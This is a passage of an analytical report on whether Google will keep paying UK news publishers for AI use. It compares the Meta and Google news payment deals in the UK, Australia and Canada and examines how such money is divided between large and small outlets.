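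A joint licensing body is the most promising way for publishers to bargain together within the law. British newspapers already have one, NLA Media Access, which sells licences to organisations that copy articles for purposes such as press monitoring. Publishers could try to extend that model to AI, and RSL Collective's blanket licence would work similarly. The arrangement is legally safer if members stay free to sell alone, but Google can then ignore the joint licence and keep making individual offers. Giving up that freedom gives the body more bargaining power but also attracts more scrutiny from the CMA.

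Parliament could remove this conflict by explicitly allowing publishers to bargain collectively, as the Australian and Canadian laws on platform payments do. The American think tank Brookings (2026) argues that governments need to act now, because today's deal structures and prices will be hard to change once they become normal. That is a reasonable worry in the UK, where a fee that bundles training with everything else could become the starting point for the next contract.

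The digital markets law behind the CMA's rule on publishers also gives the CMA an untested power to set a price. Under this "final offer mechanism", the CMA asks each side in a payment dispute for its best offer and chooses one of the two. An extreme offer is likely to lose, so both sides have a reason to be realistic. But the CMA can use the mechanism only as a last resort, after it has made a rule requiring fair payment terms and Google has broken an order enforcing that rule. Publishers can't count on this happening before The Guardian's contract comes up for renewal, around December 2027 if it runs for the reported two years.

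## What happened when earlier platform payments ended?

The most pessimistic forecast about Google's AI deals is that Google will soon stop paying publishers. The adviser who described the prisoner's dilemma to Ponsford thought Google could win the consumer AI market within two years, about the length of a contract, and would then no longer need to pay them.

Meta, Facebook's parent company, started paying for news in several countries between 2019 and 2021 but had decided by 2024 not to renew those deals. Google faced some of the same laws and mostly kept paying.

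### Facebook News

Facebook News was a separate Facebook tab for journalism. Meta paid some publishers to supply it with extra links, although they could already post their stories on Facebook for free. Axios' *Scoop* (2022) valued the American deals at about $105 million and reported that Meta would not renew funding for roughly 50 publishers after three years. Hundreds of publishers could still appear in the tab without being paid. The Washington Post had reportedly been getting more than $15 million a year, according to the Columbia Journalism Review.

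Meta paid most major UK publishers from the start of 2021. *Meta to wind down Facebook News tab* (Maher, 2023) reported that the company would start closing the tab in December 2023, honour its existing contracts and sign no more. Meta also stopped funding the Community News Project, which had spent $17 million on training and employing more than 260 local journalists since 2019. Meta had paid up to £51,000 for each reporting job over 22 months, so a hundred of these reporters cost it at most £2.8 million a year, an amount the Guardian alone may be getting from Google.

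Reach said it had given many of the project's reporters permanent jobs, so temporary funding can have lasting results. But publishers had little power to make Meta keep paying, and no UK law at the time required it to. Meta said it wanted to invest in things its users valued more. The head of Newsquest, a regional newspaper group, called Meta's decision to stop cynical. The News Media Association urged Parliament to pass the digital markets bill, which later gave the CMA its powers over Google.

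### One Australian law, two responses

Australia put more pressure on the platforms with its News Media Bargaining Code, introduced in March 2021. The code let the government "designate" a platform, which would then have to negotiate with publishers and accept arbitration if the talks failed. The government never designated a platform, but Google and Meta signed more than 30 deals under the threat of designation. A Treasury review, *News Media and Digital Platforms Mandatory Bargaining Code*, concluded that these deals were highly unlikely to have happened without the code.

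Bucy (2026) values the earlier platform payments at A$200 million to A$250 million a year. Meta's share was reportedly around A$70 million, or about a third, and went to 13 companies, according to InDaily's *Nine to axe 200 jobs as news funding cuts hit home* (2024).

Some of this money reached newsrooms. The ABC, the public broadcaster, told a parliamentary committee that it had hired 60 more journalists for its regional services and set up in ten new places, according to the Parliament of Australia's *News Media Bargaining Code*. Guardian Australia hired 40 journalists, although the deals did not directly fund all of those jobs, Crikey (2022) reported. Treasury's reviewers could not see the contracts, which limited how well they could judge the code.

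In February 2024 Meta announced that it would not renew its Australian deals. It told the committee that news links made up less than 3% of most users' feeds, and that its referrals to Australian publishers had fallen from 5.1 billion in 2020 to about 2.3 billion in 2023. Publishers replied that Meta controls the feed and had been showing people less news. Meta accepted that it had made news less prominent, but said it was responding to user feedback. Its figures are therefore weak evidence of how much news people would have read if Meta had not made that change.

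Within months, three of Australia's largest media companies were cutting jobs. Nine announced 200 job losses, about 4% of its staff, Seven West Media proposed up to 150, and News Corp Australia did not give a number. Nine's publishing division eventually made about 85 people redundant and blamed a difficult advertising market and the "collapse of the Meta deal", according to Mediaweek (2024). Seven's chief executive put more weight on the growth of streaming but said that Meta's decision "certainly has not helped". The lost payments probably contributed to the cuts, but nobody has shown how many of the jobs would have been lost anyway.

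Google renewed many of its agreements, according to The Daily Aus' *Tech giants face new News Bargaining Incentive levy*. Private Media, which publishes Crikey, told the committee that Google did so because its search engine needs news to work properly, whereas Meta doesn't need news.

On 20 August 2026 the Australian parliament passed a law meant to stop platforms from escaping in this way. Large search and social media companies will owe 2.5% of their Australian advertising revenue whether or not they carry news (Stan, 2026, *Meta, Google, TikTok, and LinkedIn now face an Australian news law*). They can reduce or eliminate this charge by signing deals with at least eight news businesses.

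A platform that earns A$4 billion from Australian advertising would owe A$100 million. Each dollar it paid a large publisher would take A$1.50 off that bill, and each dollar it paid a smaller one would take off A$2. It could clear the bill with about A$67 million of deals with large publishers or A$50 million of deals with smaller ones. No single deal can offset more than a quarter of the bill.

The law names Google and Meta among its targets but does not cover AI platforms, according to AdNews' *Last minute News Bargaining Incentive tweaks 'a meaningful improvement'* (2026). *News Bargaining Incentive passes parliament* (Gray, 2026) reported that the White House called an early draft "foreign extortion".

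### Canada's fund and Meta's ban

Canada passed its Online News Act in June 2023. Like the Australian code, it could make large platforms bargain with publishers. Google avoided this by agreeing to pay C$100 million a year, adjusted for inflation, into a fund run by the non-profit Canadian Journalism Collective. The broadcasting regulator, the CRTC, approved the arrangement in October 2024 (CRTC, 2024).

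The collective distributed more than C$96 million to 459 news businesses in the first year, according to Canadian Heritage's *Question Period Note* (2026), a government briefing. In January 2026, Google paid C$102 million for the second year. The five-year deal expires in 2029, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *Rumours of demise swirl for the Online News Act* (2026).

Meta refused to pay and began blocking news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada in August 2023. Publishers lost a free way to reach readers as well as a fee. *Old News, New Reality* (Parker, Ross and colleagues, 2024) found that Canadian outlets lost 85% of their engagement (responses such as likes and comments) on the two platforms, and 43% across all social media. Of 713 local outlets that had been active on social media, 212 stopped posting.

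In *The News Canadians Actually See*, Lavigne, Park and colleagues (2026) found that engagement with news outlets fell by 89% in rural areas and 48% in large cities between the six months before the ban and the six months after it. Several big owners of local newspapers were in financial trouble at the time, so the ban may not explain the whole difference.

Lost engagement doesn't always mean a proportional loss of readers or income. The publisher of The Tyee, an online magazine in British Columbia, said in the Reuters Institute's *How Google’s funding for Canadian news publishers is split* that the magazine once got about 20% of its traffic from Facebook but had lost nearly all of that before the ban. IndigiNews, which covers Indigenous communities, was hit harder and now spends C$16,000 to C$20,000 a year on Meta advertisements so that people on Facebook can see its stories.

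Meta now hopes to bring news back. *Meta Pressures Canadian Government to Modify or Lift Online News Act* (Heer, 2026) quotes Meta's Canadian policy director as saying that trade talks with the United States would "very likely" resolve the matter. MediaPolicy.ca reports that under the rumoured terms, Meta would pay nothing under the act but would seek AI licensing deals with publishers of its choice. The only source for these terms is an anonymous official. Global News' *Talks with Meta ‘confidential’ following reports of possible deal, Miller says* reports that the minister responsible, Marc Miller, has refused to discuss any talks.

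Google's payments of C$100 million a year in Canada continue for now. The trade union Unifor argued in a letter to Miller, *Standing up for the Online News Act and rejecting a break for Meta* (2026), that a Meta deal worth less than this would be a step backwards. The law professor Michael Geist thinks Canada has already largely given up on making platforms pay. In *From Making Web Giants Pay to Paying Media Giants* (2026), he points to about C$1.5 billion of public money for culture and news in this year's budget.

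### Why some payments lasted

The table leaves out smaller grants and compares the main payments with the pressures behind them.

| Company and country | Pressure to pay | Could it manage without news? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, UK | Complaints from publishers and a bill in Parliament | Yes | Ended when the contracts expired |
| Meta, Australia | Threat of designation | Yes | No renewal after three years |
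| Google, Australia | Threat of designation | Less easily | Google renewed many deals |
| Meta, Canada | Online News Act | Yes | Meta blocked news and paid nothing |
| Google, Canada | Online News Act | Less easily | Annual payments until 2029 |

Legal pressure led to the Australian and Canadian payments, but Meta stopped paying because it could do without news. Google found it harder to do without news and kept paying. In the UK, at any rate, public pressure alone had the least effect.

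It is hard to generalise from two companies, especially as they differ in other ways. In 2023, when California was considering a law to make platforms pay for news, Google also threatened to remove links to the state's news sites from search, and it paused Showcase arrangements there, according to the Tow Center. A company may need news in general without needing it from every state or country.

### Would Google stop paying?

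Google probably needs fresh reporting for its AI answers more than Facebook ever needed it. If a council postpones a swimming pool's closure from March to May, AI Mode can't give residents the new date until somebody publishes it.

The Tow Center argues that AI search undermines technology companies' old claim that they don't need news. Meta, for example, said that people didn't come to Facebook for news, but it has since signed AI licensing deals with Reuters, News Corp and Le Monde, among others.

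However, even if Google needs news, it may not have to pay for it. It could take the new date from the council's website, or from any newspaper that hasn't opted out. According to the Tow Center, the technology companies' new position is that they don't need to ask or pay for news, rather than that they don't need it.

This makes the adviser's forecast more plausible. If most people got their news through Google's AI, publishers would depend on it for their remaining visibility, and few could risk withdrawing their articles. Publishers depended on search in much the same way, and Google paid them nothing for ordinary search results for most of its history.

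But Australia and Canada got Google to pay when it already dominated search, partly because that dominance had drawn legislators' attention. In the UK, publishers now have a right to opt out, and the CMA has said it is ready to work on payment if needed. So even if Google won the AI market, it could not end the payments if regulators required them.

Unless a law sets how much Google must pay, it may keep paying publishers whose work it can't easily replace and offer the others less or nothing. There is no particular reason to expect this within two years. Meta's American and Australian deals ended after three years, but Google has run Showcase since 2020.

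A legal duty can also become outdated. Canada's act is about links to news, and MediaPolicy.ca expects Google to point out in 2029 that AI is replacing those links. A Canadian parliamentary committee has recommended that the government consider updating the law to deal with AI.

### Who gets left out?

When platforms choose their partners, most of the money tends to go to large publishers. The Australian committee heard that established media companies had received the bulk of the funding under the code. Man of Many, an independent lifestyle publisher, said the platforms had largely excluded publishers like itself, even though it was a registered news business. But Andrew Schreyer of Country Press Australia, which represents local and regional newspapers, said some of those papers would not exist without the payments.

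Canada spreads the money more widely. It reserves some for the public broadcaster and Indigenous outlets, and divides the rest among publishers in proportion to newsroom size. The collective initially estimated that publishers would receive C$13,798 for each full-time journalist, according to CKPG Today's *Google sends funds to journalism collective* (2025). At that rate, a group with 500 journalists would get about C$6.9 million, and a site with five about C$69,000.

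David Skok, who runs the business news site The Logic, told the Reuters Institute that "the big newsrooms get bigger and the little ones get strangled". The formula pays the same for each journalist, so it doesn't quite do that, but it doesn't help small publishers catch up either, and some get no money. IndigiNews missed out because the payment went to its former parent company. IndigiNews estimated its share at C$55,000, slightly more than a month's running costs. The Rover, a small site in Montreal, didn't qualify because it had fewer than two full-time employees.

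Australia's new law also has a formula for distributing the levy that platforms pay instead of spending money on deals. Julie Eisenberg's analysis, published by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026), explains that 10% will be split between the news agency AAP and grants for very small publishers. The rest will be shared out mainly by editorial headcount, with a 20% higher weighting for smaller, regional and some other outlets. Eisenberg still expects larger companies to benefit whether the platforms sign deals or pay the levy.

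Large publishers can also influence the rules. The Australian government planned to cap any one outlet's share of the levy money at 17%, but restored the earlier 25% cap after Nine and News Corp objected. Man of Many welcomed several changes to the law but warned that they would not reach most independent publishers, according to AdNews' *News Bargaining Incentive amendments won’t flow to independent publishers* (2026).

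Nobody outside Google knows how it divides the AI money in the UK, though some small local titles in Showcase may be getting offers. Google is also inviting up to 30 small publishers to join its 2026 UK local media AI programme. City AM's *Google to teach small publishers how to use AI amid copyright row* reports that the programme includes expert coaching and help building AI tools. An earlier round included larger companies such as DC Thomson.

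The programme could save a small newsroom a lot of time, but providing training is not the same as paying for its journalism. The local newspaper might learn to automate its events listings while Google continued to use the paper's swimming pool story in AI answers without paying for it.

Payments might also make the publishers that receive them more visible, which would harm competitors that don't. Google's pilot already gives participating publications AI overviews and audio briefings in Google News. There is no good public evidence that Google also favours its partners in AI Overviews or AI Mode.

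Research by the Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank, shows how unevenly AI services can treat news outlets. City AM reports that ChatGPT cited The Guardian in 58% of its answers to news questions and almost ignored The Telegraph, The Sun and GB News. Neither ChatGPT nor Gemini cited the BBC. But these figures don't show that payment affects citations. Testing that would require comparing how often AI services cited the same outlets before and after a deal, while allowing for paywalls and blocked crawlers.

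An effect on investment is easier to imagine. If a regional group used Google's money to hire a council reporter, an independent newspaper in the same town might lose readers and advertisers to it. Australian publishers described this kind of disadvantage to the committee, but they had an interest in getting paid, and their testimony didn't measure whether payments to one newsroom had shrunk another.

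### Money now, or a wider industry later?

Madhav Chinnappa, the former Google partnerships manager, thinks a deal might make sense for a publisher that is "optimising for the short term". But he told Ponsford that "these deals are not good" for a "sustainable pluralistic media ecosystem in the long term". Earlier payments were distributed unequally, which supports his worry about pluralism. Canada's fund reached hundreds of outlets because they qualified under a public scheme, whereas Google chooses which publishers get an AI contract.

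The argument for accepting a short contract is that publishers need to pay for journalism now and will be free to take a better offer later. Good evidence supports the first point. The ABC's extra regional reporters produced journalism while Meta was paying, and many of Reach's trainees stayed on.

The reported right to leave at 90 days' notice protects publishers from only some of the risks. Meta ended the payments in the UK and Australia, and a publisher's right to leave could not have kept the money coming. Publishers can reduce this risk by spending the fee on things that might outlast it, such as training reporters or winning subscribers. That is harder for publishers that, according to Kint, already count on Showcase money in their annual budgets.
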